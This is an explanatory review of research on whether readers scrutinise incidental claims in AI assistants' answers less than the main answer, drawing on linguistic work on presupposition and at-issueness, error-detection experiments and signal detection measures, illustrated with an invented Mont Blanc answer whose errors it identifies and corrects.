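# Do people check the incidental claims in AI answers as closely as the main answer?

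## What is an aside, and what would it mean to check it less?

AI assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually include more in their answers than the user asked for, such as a date, a cause, some background or a practical tip. The main answer is the part that settles the user's question. An aside is a factual claim that the user did not ask for and that the main answer does not need. An aside can be false while the main answer is right, so a reader who checks only the main answer may pick up a false belief along with a true one. Linguists, psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction have each studied parts of this problem, often in experiments that did not involve AI.

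### A specimen answer

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mont Blanc, and the assistant replies:

> On the summit of Mont Blanc, first climbed in 1788, water boils at about 84 °C. The figure is the same on the Swiss side of the summit as on the Italian side. Pressure cookers save time by lowering the boiling point of water.

The main answer, about 84 °C, is right, but the rest contains three errors. Jacques Balmat and Michel-Gabriel Paccard made the first ascent in August 1786. The summit has no Swiss side, because it lies on the border between France and Italy. A pressure cooker raises the boiling point of water, which is why food cooks faster in it.

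The three errors differ in grammar. "First climbed in 1788" is an appositive, a phrase or clause between commas that adds a side fact about something just named. The existence of a Swiss side is a presupposition, which is content taken for granted instead of asserted. The second sentence asserts only that two figures are equal, and a reader who disputed this would still be assuming that a Swiss side exists. The remark about pressure cookers is a plain assertion in its own sentence.

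A claim the user didn't ask for is not an aside if the main answer depends on it. For example, if the assistant had also given the summit's height and air pressure, and had worked out the boiling point from them, an error in the pressure would put the answer of 84 °C in doubt.

### Off the question, subordinate, unimportant

The date 1788 isn't what the user asked about, appears in a subordinate part of the sentence, and probably matters little to them. These three properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

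Linguists describe the first in terms of the question under discussion, which is the question speakers are trying to settle at that point in a conversation. Content that addresses this question is at-issue, and all other content is not. Kim and Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*, give the example of someone who mentions that Sally, Dave's girlfriend, met the governor of Illinois at a restaurant. The meeting is at-issue, so a reply about Sally's love life sounds odd unless the person replying first signals a detour with something like "hey, wait a minute."

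A flat "no" is a rough test of which claim is the main point, since listeners tend to take it as denying that claim. Syrett and Koev (2014), in *Experimental Evidence for the Truth Conditional Contribution and Shifting Information Status*, gave 38 students short dialogues between two people. In one, a speaker said that her friend Sophie, a classical violinist, had performed a piece by Mozart. The students chose whether the other speaker's "no" denied that Sophie was a violinist or that she had performed the piece. They chose the main clause 73.9% of the time and the appositive 26.1%. When a relative clause came at the end of the sentence ("The symphony hired my friend Sophie, who is a classical violinist"), students took the "no" to deny it about a third of the time. Being at-issue therefore seems to be a matter of degree. It also depends on what the user wants to know. If the person asking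 about Mont Blanc wants to know how to cook pasta up there, the remark about pressure cookers becomes much more relevant to the question.

Grammar is a poor guide to which claims are asides. The pressure-cooker sentence is a main clause, but it is at least as far from the literal question as the date. The main answer can also sit in a subordinate clause, as it would if the assistant had written that Mont Blanc, where water boils at about 84 °C, is the highest mountain in the Alps.

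A claim can be important even if it doesn't answer the question and appears in a subordinate part of the sentence. Suppose someone asks how often an adult may take ibuprofen. The assistant gives the correct interval and mentions in passing that the drug raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, a blood thinner. For a user on warfarin, that interaction matters more than the answer. Syrett and Koev repeat a starker example from the linguist Christopher Potts: "Charlie, an infamous axe murderer, is at the door!" The appositive, "an infamous axe murderer," matters more than the main clause because it gives the reason not to open the door.

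People also tend to judge a sentence false when an aside in it is false. In a further experiment, Syrett and Koev asked people to judge sentences such as "Australia, which is a planet, is in the Southern hemisphere". When the main clause was true and a mid-sentence appositive was false, participants called the sentence true only 6% of the time. The errors were obvious and participants had been asked to judge truth, so this is weak evidence about what readers would notice unprompted. But it does show that people who notice a false aside treat it as part of what the speaker claimed.

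### Vigilance, trust, reliance and scrutiny

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the checks people run on what others tell them, and on who is telling them, before they believe it. On their account, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust and makes ordinary trust possible. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people stroll at ease because they monitor one another's paths, mostly without being aware of it. Hearers first interpret a message as if they were going to accept it, then accept it only if they find no reason to doubt it.

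These checks take effort, and Sperber and colleagues expect people to spend almost none on information that could not possibly matter to them. This applies to an aside only if it is irrelevant to the reader, and the warfarin case shows that a claim can be off the question and still highly relevant to the person reading it.

Readers can be vigilant about a claim's source or about its content. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that an AI assistant gives readers little basis for judging the source. A human speaker has a reputation and known interests, but an assistant offers mainly a fluent and confident manner, which is the same whether the claim is right or wrong. The reader must then judge the content, and the quick, automatic check of content catches only claims that conflict with something the reader already knows. It would not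 catch a wrong date for the first ascent of Mont Blanc, such as 1788, if the reader had never heard the right one. Kubsch's account is theoretical, and its central part, a disposition to act on doubts about the content when the prose sounds confident, remains untested.

Trust is an attitude towards a system, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or adopting it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, note that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted the AI's competence, especially in mathematics, but used it heavily because it was available at two in the morning, when no human expert was. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*,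 also note that people may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever their attitude to it.

Scrutiny is any observable act of evaluating a claim, such as spotting an error, asking for a source or looking the claim up. How much people scrutinize a claim may not match how much they trust or rely on it. Someone who distrusts AI assistants on principle may still copy the date 1788 into an essay without checking it, and someone who trusts them completely may look it up out of curiosity.

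Researchers call reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. This is easy to score when a system recommends one option and the user accepts or rejects it. The Mont Blanc answer is right in one place and wrong in three, so relying on it appropriately means accepting one part and rejecting the others. Ibrahim and colleagues list partly correct output among the features of language models that complicate older measures of reliance.

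### How researchers measure scrutiny

Error detection is the most direct measure. Researchers plant false claims in a text and count how many of them readers flag. But the task itself prompts readers to check, and as Kubsch points out, the real issue is whether they would evaluate anything without a prompt. Readers can also flag only the errors they can recognise. A reader who doesn't flag 1788 may be careless, or may know nothing about the history of climbing. A fair comparison therefore needs errors that are equally hard to recognise in the main answer and in the aside.

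Response times can reveal that people are checking claims without being asked to, because people slow down at claims that contradict what they know. They can also differ when verdicts don't. In the experiment with sentences like the one about Australia, participants were just as ready to reject a sentence for one false part as for two, but they took about 6.3 seconds to rate their confidence when only the mid-sentence appositive was false, compared with 5.1 seconds when both parts were. A delay shows that something caused difficulty, but not whether the reader went on to doubt the claim.

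*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studies real conversations with assistants and counts two kinds of reply as scrutiny: checking, as when a user asks "What is your source?", and challenging, when the user disputes or corrects the answer. The chat records do not include clicks on sources or searches made elsewhere, so a user who looks up the first ascent, finds 1786 and moves on to the next question counts as accepting the answer.

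Browser logs could capture such look-ups, but not the checks readers make from memory, and a search for Mont Blanc may reflect interest rather than doubt. Researchers can also ask readers days later when the mountain was first climbed. A wrong answer shows that the error survived, but not whether the reader never checked or checked and forgot the result. Questionnaires about checking habits are weaker still, because readers have nothing to report about a check they never made.

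### Weaker discrimination, or a greater readiness to say "true"

Suppose an experiment finds that readers catch 80% of errors in main answers but only 60% in asides. The drop could mean that readers are worse at telling true asides from false ones (a loss of discrimination), or that they tell them apart just as well but are more willing to let a doubtful aside pass (a shift in response bias).

Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists first developed for perception, separates the two. It needs the hit rate H, the share of false claims that readers flag, and also the false-alarm rate FA, the share of true claims that they flag by mistake. With z for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

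d′ = z(H) − z(FA)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination and is zero when readers do no better than chance. The second, c, measures response bias and rises as readers become more reluctant to flag anything. The table gives invented results for readers who judge 100 false and 100 true claims in each position.

| | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | d′ | c |
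|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main answers | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Asides, if readers say "true" more readily | 60 | 8 | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Asides, if readers discriminate less well | 60 | 40 | 0.51 | 0 |

An experimenter who counted only the errors caught could not tell the last two rows apart. The difference lies in the true claims. Readers who have become more lenient seldom object to a true aside, whereas readers who discriminate badly object to 40 of them. (Studies of misinformation often define a hit as a true statement that people accept. The sign of c then flips, so that in *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, for example, a negative value means a readiness to answer "true".)

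*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), by researchers developing a commercial test of AI skills, applies these formulas to people who check AI-assisted work. The paper warns that scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion, since a candidate who objects to everything gets full marks. It also addresses the problem that a single answer holds few errors, so a reader often catches all or none of them, and z is infinite at hit rates of 0 and 1. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors. A reader who catches all three errors in the Mont Blanc answer then has a hit rate of 3.5/4, or 0.875, and one who catches none has 0.5/4, or 0.125. These estimates are too coarse to mean much until researchers combine many answers.

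Confusing the two explanations has misled researchers before. Bad News is an online game that teaches players the tricks behind false news, and early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) report in *Re-examining the bad news game* that when two of them re-analysed the data with signal detection methods, the players in all but two cases had become more sceptical of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false. One of the exceptions was a large Indian study that had used different headlines before and after the game without swapping the sets between participants. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants, swapped the sets, and found no reliable change in discrimination or bias.

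### Calibration

A reader is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the claims they feel 80% sure of are true. In the Australia experiment, participants' confidence roughly followed their accuracy. On clear-cut control sentences, they were right 93.3% of the time and rated their confidence at 4.6 out of 5. On obscure ones, such as whether Ratanakiri is a province of Cambodia, they were right 45.3% of the time and their confidence fell to 2.2. A five-point scale does not measure probabilities, so these figures cannot show how well calibrated the participants were.

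A model's confidence may be the probability it assigns to a claim or the certainty its wording conveys. A hedge does not amount to calibration. The word "about" in "about 84 °C" marks a rounded number, and the answer gives the date with no hedge. Good overall calibration can also hide a problem with asides. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 50 main answers and 50 asides, and is right about 45 of the main answers and 35 of the asides. Its accuracy across all 100 claims is 80%, which matches its confidence, but it is underconfident about its main answers and overconfident about its asides.

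Kubsch uses "calibrated" in another sense, to describe scrutiny that fits the reader's evidence. A reader with no reason to doubt the date 1788 could accept it and still be calibrated in that sense, even though the date is wrong.

Testing whether readers check asides less requires measures of scrutiny that separate discrimination from bias. Researchers can study whether models get asides wrong more often by splitting answers into single claims and counting the errors among the central and peripheral ones. Neither result would settle whether checking asides less is a mistake. Readers might neglect asides and lose little if the errors there were rare or harmless. They might also check both parts equally but still too little, if missing an error such as a wrong drug interaction is far worse than spending a minute to look it up.

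## Do readers miss more errors when the error is off the main point?

Readers miss more errors in claims that are off the main point. In the best-controlled experiments, the difference is about eight to eleven percentage points. Psychologists and linguists have studied this since the 1970s by putting false claims in sentences and varying where the claims appear. None of their studies used answers written by an AI system, so applying the results to AI answers is an inference. Most of the studies also asked participants to look for false statements, which makes participants more alert than people who simply want information.

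### Girls on scooters and Moses on the ark

*Evaluating information for truthfulness* (Baker and Wagner, 1987) describes an experiment that Hornby published in 1974. He gave people a sentence such as "It is the girl that is riding the bicycle", showed them a picture for a fraction of a second, and asked whether the sentence described it accurately. The wording takes for granted that someone is riding a bicycle, and the new information is that the rider is a girl. People noticed a mismatch less often when the picture showed a girl on a scooter than when it showed a boy on a bicycle. But with so little time, they probably looked for the girl first, and some may never have seen what she was riding. The result may therefore reflect where people look more than how carefully they compare a claim with what they know.

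In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked college students how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's and the researchers had told them that some questions would contain wrong names. Psychologists now call this error the Moses illusion. The students read each question aloud before answering, so they had not skipped the name. People miss a wrong name only if it is plausible. When the question named Nixon instead of Moses, no student made the mistake.

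One possible reason for the illusion is that the question is about the number of animals, so the wrong name is not part of the main point. Erickson and Mattson tested this by asking students whether the statement "Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark" was true or false. Students still missed the error, so the researchers rejected the explanation. Baker and Wagner thought this was premature, because a statement also has a main point and students may still have thought the number was the part to check. Neither version can show whether the explanation is right, because neither puts the error in the main point for comparison.

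Bredart and Modolo (1988) found that people were more likely to notice that Moses had replaced Noah when the name was the main point of the sentence ("It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark") than when it was not ("It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark"), as Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025) recount in *Presupposition*. But the first wording is almost a question about who took the animals, so it may prompt a check that an ordinary sentence would not.

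### Moving a false fact between clauses

Baker and Wagner wanted errors that students could certainly recognise and that fitted equally well in either part of a sentence. They wrote pairs of well-known facts about the same thing and changed a single word to make one fact in each pair false. After 28 students had rated the statements, the researchers kept the 36 pairs that students judged correctly and with most confidence. They built two sentences from each pair. One sentence about the liver had the false claim that it is found only in humans in the main clause, and the true claim that heavy drinking often damages it between commas. The other had the true claim in the main clause and the false one between commas.

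In Experiment 1, 32 undergraduates listened to 64 recorded sentences and had ten seconds to respond to each. They had to answer "false" if any part of a sentence was false. Each student heard 18 sentences with the false fact in the main clause and 18 with it in the subordinate clause, along with true sentences and fillers. On average, they caught 16.00 of the 18 errors in main clauses (89%) and 14.59 of the 18 in subordinate clauses (81%). The difference held across both students and sentences.

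However, the main clause always came last, so students might have remembered the end of the sentence better. Baker and Wagner doubted this because students usually answered within seven seconds of the start of the sentence, well within the span of working memory. A separate group of students could also repeat every sentence word for word. This makes forgetting unlikely, but people may still pay more attention to what they heard last.

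Experiment 2 tested whether people neglect whatever comes first in a sentence. The researchers asked 63 undergraduates to read 20 short paragraphs at their own pace, rereading if they wished, and to underline anything false and explain why. Fourteen of the paragraphs contained one planted error each. For 33 students, the error was in a sentence with a subordinate clause, such as "Hieroglyphics, which is usually associated with the Russians, is a kind of picture writing", or in a version with the clauses exchanged, which put the error in the main clause. The other 30 read the same facts joined by "and", which gives the two claims equal rank. If people neglect whatever comes first, they should do so in both kinds of sentence.

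Afterwards the students took a multiple-choice test. For each fact, they chose the answer they believed to be correct and the answer the paragraph had given. Baker and Wagner used the students' beliefs to correct the detection scores. A student who underlined five of seven errors, but did not know the truth about one of the two she missed, scored 5/6 instead of 5/7. The answers about the paragraph showed whether students had registered the false claim at all.

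| Sentence type and place of the error | Errors detected (corrected) | False claim later recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate clause, first half | .69 | .92 |
| Main clause, second half | .80 | .89 |
| Joined by "and", first half | .78 | .92 |
| Joined by "and", second half | .79 | .91 |

Students showed no such gap when the clauses were joined by "and", so clause order alone cannot explain why they missed errors in subordinate clauses. They had not skipped those clauses either, because they later recognised the false claims in them as often as any others. A student could therefore leave a sentence unmarked despite knowing that hieroglyphics were Egyptian and later remembering that the paragraph had linked them with the Russians.

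The memory test was easy because students only had to choose among three options. Baker and Wagner grant that asking them to recall the claims unaided might have revealed shallower reading of the subordinate clauses. The difference between the two kinds of sentence was also only just statistically significant. Both experiments report how often readers caught errors in each type of clause, but not how often they wrongly flagged correct claims there, so it is unclear whether readers were worse at telling errors from correct claims in subordinate clauses or more willing to let those claims pass.

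Position may also matter in a way the "and" sentences could not test. Baker and Wagner's subordinate clauses always interrupted the main clause and never ended the sentence. *The information structure of complex sentences* (Wilke, 2023) reports six experiments on which clause readers treat as the main point. Wilke timed readers when a following "it" turned out to refer to something in one clause or the other. A clause's position mattered more than whether it was main or subordinate. When a subordinate clause ended the sentence, readers were even more likely to treat it as the main point than the main clause before it. Wilke's readers were not looking for errors, but the finding suggests that Baker and Wagner used the kind of clause that readers most readily treat as background, and that a false "which" clause at the end of a sentence might get more scrutiny.

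### A warning, and a paragraph about Ronald Reagan

Baker's interest in the problem grew out of a 1985 experiment in which college students read passages adapted from textbooks. One explained that governors often socialise with legislators to win them over, and mentioned that Ronald Reagan, "as governor of Montana", used to invite groups of them home to play with his model trains. Only 24% of students noticed the error when Baker asked them to underline anything hard to understand, compared with 51% when she warned them that some passages would contradict what they knew. Most of the students who missed it said afterwards that they knew Reagan had been governor of California.

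The passage closely resembles an aside in an AI answer, because the reader is learning about governors and the state is incidental. But no version put the error on the main point, so the figures show how much a warning helps, not whether the error's position made it harder to catch. The warned students still did much worse than those in Experiment 2, who caught 69% of errors even in subordinate clauses. Baker and Wagner attribute this to the difficulty of the 1985 task. Its passages were about 250 words long, compared with an average of 95 in Experiment 2, and the warned students also had to look for two other kinds of problem.

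In a 1982 study, Baker and Anderson planted contradictions within paragraphs and found that students identified them more often when they concerned a main idea than when they concerned a detail. They defined importance by what the paragraph was about, not by sentence structure. This matters for AI answers, where many asides are full sentences. The false remark about pressure cookers in the Mont Blanc answer would count as a detail in Baker and Anderson's study, although it would not count as subordinate in Baker and Wagner's experiments.

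### Changing the question instead of the sentence

Changing the question is a more direct way to move a claim off the main point. Giunta, Mazzarella and Domaneschi examined this factor in *Are Presuppositions Really Misleading?* (2025), along with how a sentence encodes the claim and how reliable its source is. According to *At-Issueness in Misinformation Detection*, a preregistered 2026 study that adapted their task, they found that people detect false information faster and more accurately when it is at-issue, meaning that it addresses the question.

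In the 2026 study, 400 people recruited online, half of them reading in a non-native language, read a short crime report and then a dialogue in which a policeman questioned an informant. They judged whether the informant's answer was true. Six of the twelve answers contained false information. The researchers varied the policeman's question so that the false claim either addressed what he wanted to know or was background information. Accuracy fell sharply when the false claim was background information. Even when participants judged such an answer correctly, they took longer.

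This design is the closest of these to a conversation with an assistant, because a question determines which part of the reply is the main answer. But participants had already read the facts and were evaluating a reply to someone else's question, whereas a user asks a question to learn the answer. The conference abstract gives significance levels without detection rates, so it shows that detection dropped, but not by how much.

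The researchers expected that reading in a second language might widen the gap, because readers under strain might concentrate on the claims that matter, or narrow it, because they might have trouble telling from the syntax which claims those were. Non-native speakers were slower than native speakers but slightly more accurate, both on claims that answered the question and on claims that did not. Among non-native speakers who scored below 70 on a language test, accuracy did not differ reliably between the two kinds of claim. Those with higher scores showed a clear gap and were the most accurate group on claims that answered the question. Splitting the non-native speakers at 70 produced smaller groups, so the missing gap among weaker readers is only suggestive. If that result is real, the gap depends partly on reading well enough to recognise the main point.

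### The combs that the cat never saw

Giunta and colleagues studied presupposition with a short cartoon in which a cat wrecks a bathroom and tries to eat some toothbrushes, which it dislikes. Italian graduate students then heard recorded sentences about the cartoon and marked each one true, false or "I don't know". The researchers analysed answers from 86 students, who had each heard 20 sentences. Six of the sentences misdescribed the cartoon, and the researchers could present each error as either asserted or presupposed.

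One of the false claims was that there were combs in the bathroom. Some students heard it as an assertion ("There were combs, and the cat didn't like them"). Others heard a sentence that presupposed it ("The cat did not like the combs"), with the stress on either the cat or the combs. Linguists call the stressed, newsworthy part of a sentence its focus, and some argue that a presupposition in focus becomes a second main point. If so, stressing the combs should have helped students notice that there weren't any.

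Readers didn't miss more errors when the error was in the background. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. For claims like the one about the combs, presupposing the error lowered the average score by 0.33 when it was in the background and by 0.31 when it was in focus. A drop of that size would result if about one answer in six flipped from right to wrong. The researchers also tried presuppositions in clauses beginning with "when", such as "When the cat scratches its nose, the master is singing in the shower". Those drops were somewhat smaller, at 0.19 in the background and 0.26 in focus, but the difference between the two constructions could easily be due to chance.

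A week later the students judged the same false claims again without rewatching the cartoon. This time all the claims were plain assertions ("There were combs"), following a design Loftus used in 1975 to study leading questions. Students still did worse on claims they had first heard as presuppositions in a "when" clause, by 0.24 if the claim had been in the background and by 0.22 if it had been in focus. For claims like the one about the combs, the difference was 0.18 for background presuppositions, which was not statistically significant, and close to zero for those in focus.

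Giunta and colleagues conclude that stress and sentence type jointly affect what people remember. The evidence for this is thin, because the two constructions did not differ significantly after a week and each student had heard only one false sentence of each kind. The evidence that presupposing an error has an immediate effect is stronger. After a week, students accepted the false claim about objects such as the combs more often than they rejected it, even if they had first heard it as an assertion.

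In *Presupposition, assertion, and epistemic vigilance across development*, Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 7-year-olds, 10-year-olds and adults. Every age group was more likely to accept a false claim when it was presupposed. Background presuppositions misled 10-year-olds more than adults, and may also have misled 7-year-olds more than adults.

### Taken for granted, or merely off the question?

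These experiments don't resolve the disagreement about which property of a claim makes people miss errors in it. When a speaker presupposes a claim, listeners are expected to treat it as settled, and that alone might discourage checking. But presupposed claims are also usually not what the question is about, and people may overlook them only for that reason.

Giunta and colleagues take the first view and argue that the older experiments had not really tested it. They say the sentences used by Hornby, and by Bredart and Modolo, varied which part was in focus, and so compared what speakers are already thinking about with what is new. But speakers can presuppose something without anyone thinking about it. "It is Mary that travelled to Paris" sounds odd unless people are already wondering who made the trip. It also presupposes that Mary exists, which nobody needs to be thinking about. In the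 cartoon experiment, presupposed errors were equally hard to catch in and out of focus, which suggests that focus had little to do with the difficulty.

However, focus is not the same as being at issue. "The cat did not like the *combs*" would be a natural answer to "What did the cat dislike?" but a strange one to "Were there any combs?" The combs' existence was therefore not at issue wherever the stress fell, so the experiment could not show what would happen if someone had asked about it.

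Readers missed more errors in the clauses between commas in Baker and Wagner's sentences, even though those clauses add information without treating it as settled. This is evidence against presupposition as the main cause. Peters, Çapar and colleagues (2025), in *The weight of words*, also found no general advantage for presupposed claims. They had 200 people read short stories that introduced a claim in different ways. One claim was that ancient Peruvians had used the Nazca lines, giant drawings on a desert plain, as a solar calendar. People found the claim about as credible when the story presupposed it, as in a remark that many people are still not aware of it, as when the story asserted it. They found it less credible than an assertion when the story implied it with a phrase like "did not ... anymore". The negation may partly explain that result, since the surrounding sentence also affected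 credibility in a follow-up experiment. The study does not directly contradict the cartoon experiment, because it measured belief in claims that most readers had no way to check.

The 2026 study of second-language readers gives the best support for the view that being off the question is enough to make readers miss more errors, because the researchers changed the policeman's question instead of the grammar of the claim. It does not fully separate this explanation from presupposition. The abstract describes the off-question claims as "non-negotiated and backgrounded", so readers may also have felt that the policeman and the informant treated them as settled. A cleaner test would use presupposed and asserted versions of the same error, each both on and off the question. On present evidence, presupposition is not necessary for the effect, but it may well add to it. For AI answers, this means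 that an openly asserted aside is likely to get less scrutiny than the main answer, and that a presupposed aside, such as a passing mention of "the Swiss side of Mont Blanc", may get less still.

### False appositives and contradictory paragraphs

Two sets of results seem to point the other way. In the first, Syrett and Koev found that people almost always rejected a sentence like the one that calls Australia a planet. They were about as strict when the false appositive came at the end of the sentence (2% called true) or when only the main clause was false (3%). But they called 16% of sentences true when the false appositive was inflammatory, such as a claim that Australia is "part of the Axis of Evil".

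In another experiment, 25 undergraduates rated sentences from −2 (false) to 2 (true), with 0 for sentences that were neither. Sentences with a false appositive averaged −1.68, close to the −1.61 average for sentences that joined a true claim and a false one with "and". The students also rated the appositive sentences faster, in 4.4 seconds compared with 5.4. These results give no sign that the students overlooked false appositives.

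However, the researchers had chosen errors that students would find obvious, and when people catch nearly every error, any gap must be small. Baker and Wagner's listeners judged whole sentences in much the same way and also rejected most of those with a false subordinate clause. Syrett and Koev's results do rule out one explanation of the gap, that people notice a false appositive but call the sentence true because its main point is right.

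That explanation is harder to rule out for presuppositions. The students in the rating experiment also saw sentences that took a false description for granted, such as "The state of Boston hosts a marathon every year". They placed 27% of these ratings on the true side of the scale, compared with 7% for false appositives. Some may have missed the error, while others may have seen it and thought it beside the point. The same doubt applies to the cartoon experiment, where a student who remembered that the cat disliked the toothbrushes might have accepted "combs" as close enough. The effect was weaker when the students were retested a week later with direct questions about the combs.

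Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) present a second challenge in *The illusion of knowing*. They told 94 students that texts might contain contradictions and asked them to find any. Each student read three texts, and in two of them the last sentence contradicted the one before. For example, one passage described frequent swings in political opinion. In one version, the last sentence offered an explanation for "this stability", which treats the false information as already given. In the other, it concluded that confusion was "stabilizing political opinions", which presents the false information as new.

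Students caught contradictions more often when they were marked as given ("this stability") than when they were marked as new, the opposite of what we would expect if readers check given information less. In texts of one paragraph, students found 89% of the contradictions marked as given and 68% of those marked as new. When two introductory paragraphs came first, they found 64% and 38%. The researchers were mainly interested in students who missed a contradiction and still rated their understanding as high. In the longer texts, this happened 23% of the time for given information and 51% of the time for new information.

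Baker and Wagner explain the reversal by the kind of checking that each task required. The word "this" makes readers look for the stability in the previous sentence, where they find its opposite. A clause about hieroglyphics and the Russians doesn't prompt readers to search their own knowledge in the same way. The explanation is plausible, and Glenberg and colleagues had predicted their result on similar grounds. The two versions also differed in more than whether the information was given or new. The phrase about stabilising opinions comes at the end of its sentence, in a subordinate position, so it isn't a clear case of information on the main point. In an AI answer, a false aside may be easier to catch if it refers back to something earlier and contradicts it than if it refers to nothing earlier, as with a false date for the first ascent of Mont Blanc.

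### The size of the gap, and ordinary reading

In Baker and Wagner's two experiments, moving an error from the main clause to a subordinate clause raised the share of errors that students missed from 11% to 19% in one and from 20% to 31% in the other. The absolute increases are modest, but students missed between half and three-quarters more errors. Other features of a reading task have larger effects. The warning about false facts raised detection of the error about Reagan's state by 27 percentage points, and two extra paragraphs lowered detection of the contradictions in Glenberg and colleagues' study by 25 to 30 points. The length of an answer might therefore cause readers to miss more errors than the position of a claim within it does.

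Baker and Wagner expected the gap to be larger in everyday reading, since it appeared even among people who were looking for errors. But the gap could also shrink if people who aren't told to look for errors check hardly anything, because they would then miss most errors wherever they appeared. Before their main experiment, Glenberg and colleagues gave 24 students a 1,600-word text without telling them to look for contradictions. A passage near the end contradicted what the text had implied earlier, yet 92% of the students said they were fairly or very certain that they had understood it.

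Baker and Wagner also chose facts that nearly all students knew, and corrected the scores in Experiment 2 when a student did not. Someone who asks an assistant a question usually lacks the answer, and so may be unable to recognise an error in it, but may know more about the asides. For example, a user who does not know the temperature at which water boils on Mont Blanc could still know how a pressure cooker works, and might catch the false remark about it while accepting whatever temperature the assistant gives. To check the temperature, the user would have to look it up or ask for a source, and none of these experiments measured whether people do that more often for a main answer than for an aside.

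## Why would a reader let an aside pass?

Many readers in these experiments knew the relevant facts and still missed errors, especially those outside the main point. Researchers have proposed that people save their effort for claims that matter to them, go along with whatever a speaker takes for granted, compare words with their knowledge only roughly, or believe what they read unless something stops them. More than one of these explanations may be true, but they imply that different errors in an AI answer would get through. Almost all the evidence for them comes from human speech and writing.

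### Effort goes to what the reader wants to know

To illustrate how little effort people put into checking irrelevant claims, Sperber and colleagues describe a radio comment about a sport you neither know nor care about. You wouldn't bother to decide whether to believe it. If you had to guess, you might say it was true, simply because someone had said it. A reader who asks an AI for a boiling point may treat an aside about the year of a first ascent the same way.

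Their theory also explains how people can miss an error they know enough to catch. Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know. But understanding a sentence brings a few related beliefs to mind, and Sperber and colleagues argue that people test the sentence against those beliefs with little extra effort. Contradictions with other beliefs go unnoticed. The question about Mont Blanc gets readers thinking about pressure and boiling, so the false remark about pressure cookers should clash with something they already have in mind. The false date, 1788, may not, even for a reader who could have given the correct one, 1786, if asked. If this is right, readers are more likely to notice an error in an aside on the same subject as the question than in one that changes the subject.

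Readers who notice that an aside conflicts with what they believe may still accept it. If you think Gil is in his early twenties and he tells you he is 29, you correct your belief, because you weren't sure of it and Gil should know. Someone who vaguely remembers 1786 might likewise trust the assistant over their memory.

Baker and Wagner's listeners missed more errors in subordinate clauses than in main clauses, even though both mattered equally to their task. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers simply direct effort to what they need. The theory could still hold if picking out the main point is part of understanding a sentence and instructions cannot stop people from doing it. But then a reader's goals would only partly control what gets checked.

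### Going along with what a speaker takes for granted

A presupposition may pass because questioning it would hold up the conversation. If someone remarks that all Fred's children are asleep, listeners who had never heard of any children start taking it for granted that Fred has some. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, called this process accommodation and said it happens only within limits, and only if nobody objects. He compared a conversation to a baseball game whose running score includes whatever the participants take for granted. A baseball score doesn't change to make an illegal move legal, but the conversational score can change to include what a remark presupposes.

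Letting an aside pass is often sensible, as Stalnaker (2002) shows in *Common Ground*. Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister, but Alice obviously knows whether she has one, so he believes her. He may even reject her excuse and tell her that her sister can take a bus, while still accepting that the sister exists. An assistant that mentions "the Swiss side" of Mont Blanc benefits from the same habit, although it doesn't know the border the way Alice knows her own family.

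Readers are less likely to let an aside pass if it is implausible. Kissine and Pantazi (2021), in *Pragmatic Accommodation*, imagine a colleague who arrives late and explains that her car wouldn't start. Listeners may doubt the excuse, but they will hardly question whether she owns a car. If she says that her camel wouldn't wake up, they will question whether she owns a camel. A Swiss side of Mont Blanc is closer to the car, since it sounds plausible enough that readers may not question it.

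People can accept a claim for the sake of a conversation without believing it. Stalnaker defines accepting a claim as treating it as true for some reason, while ignoring the possibility that it is false. A claim is common ground when everyone in the conversation accepts it for the purposes of that conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Nobody has to believe the claim itself. In one of his examples, Alice looks at the baby daughter in Bob's arms and asks, "How old is he?" Bob could answer "four months" without correcting her, and he would then be accepting for the moment that the baby is a boy, which he knows is false.

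So a user might read about the Swiss side and carry on with the conversation without forming a belief about the border. But the distinction may not protect people much. Kissine and Pantazi point to experiments, begun by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, in which people tacitly went along with false presuppositions and their beliefs changed over the long term. A reader who knows nothing about the border has no separate belief to fall back on, unlike Bob, who knows that his baby is a girl.

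In *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics*, Lombardi Vallauri (2021) offers a reason why people challenge presuppositions less often than assertions. People become critical, he argues, when they notice that someone is trying to change their mind. An assertion makes that attempt obvious, but a presupposition feels partly like the listener's own knowledge. He reports that in texts totaling about a million characters, implicit wording that conveyed doubtful content made up 21% of political speeches and 0.08% of university lessons. These figures suggest that politicians find such wording useful, but they don't measure its effect on listeners.

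Lombardi Vallauri also discusses recordings of brain activity that seem to count against shallow processing, because presuppositions took more effort to process than assertions. He suggests that the effort of fitting in a new assumption may leave less for evaluating it. This is most plausible for speech, where the next sentence arrives before the listener has finished with the last, and less so for an AI answer, where the reader can stop and go back.

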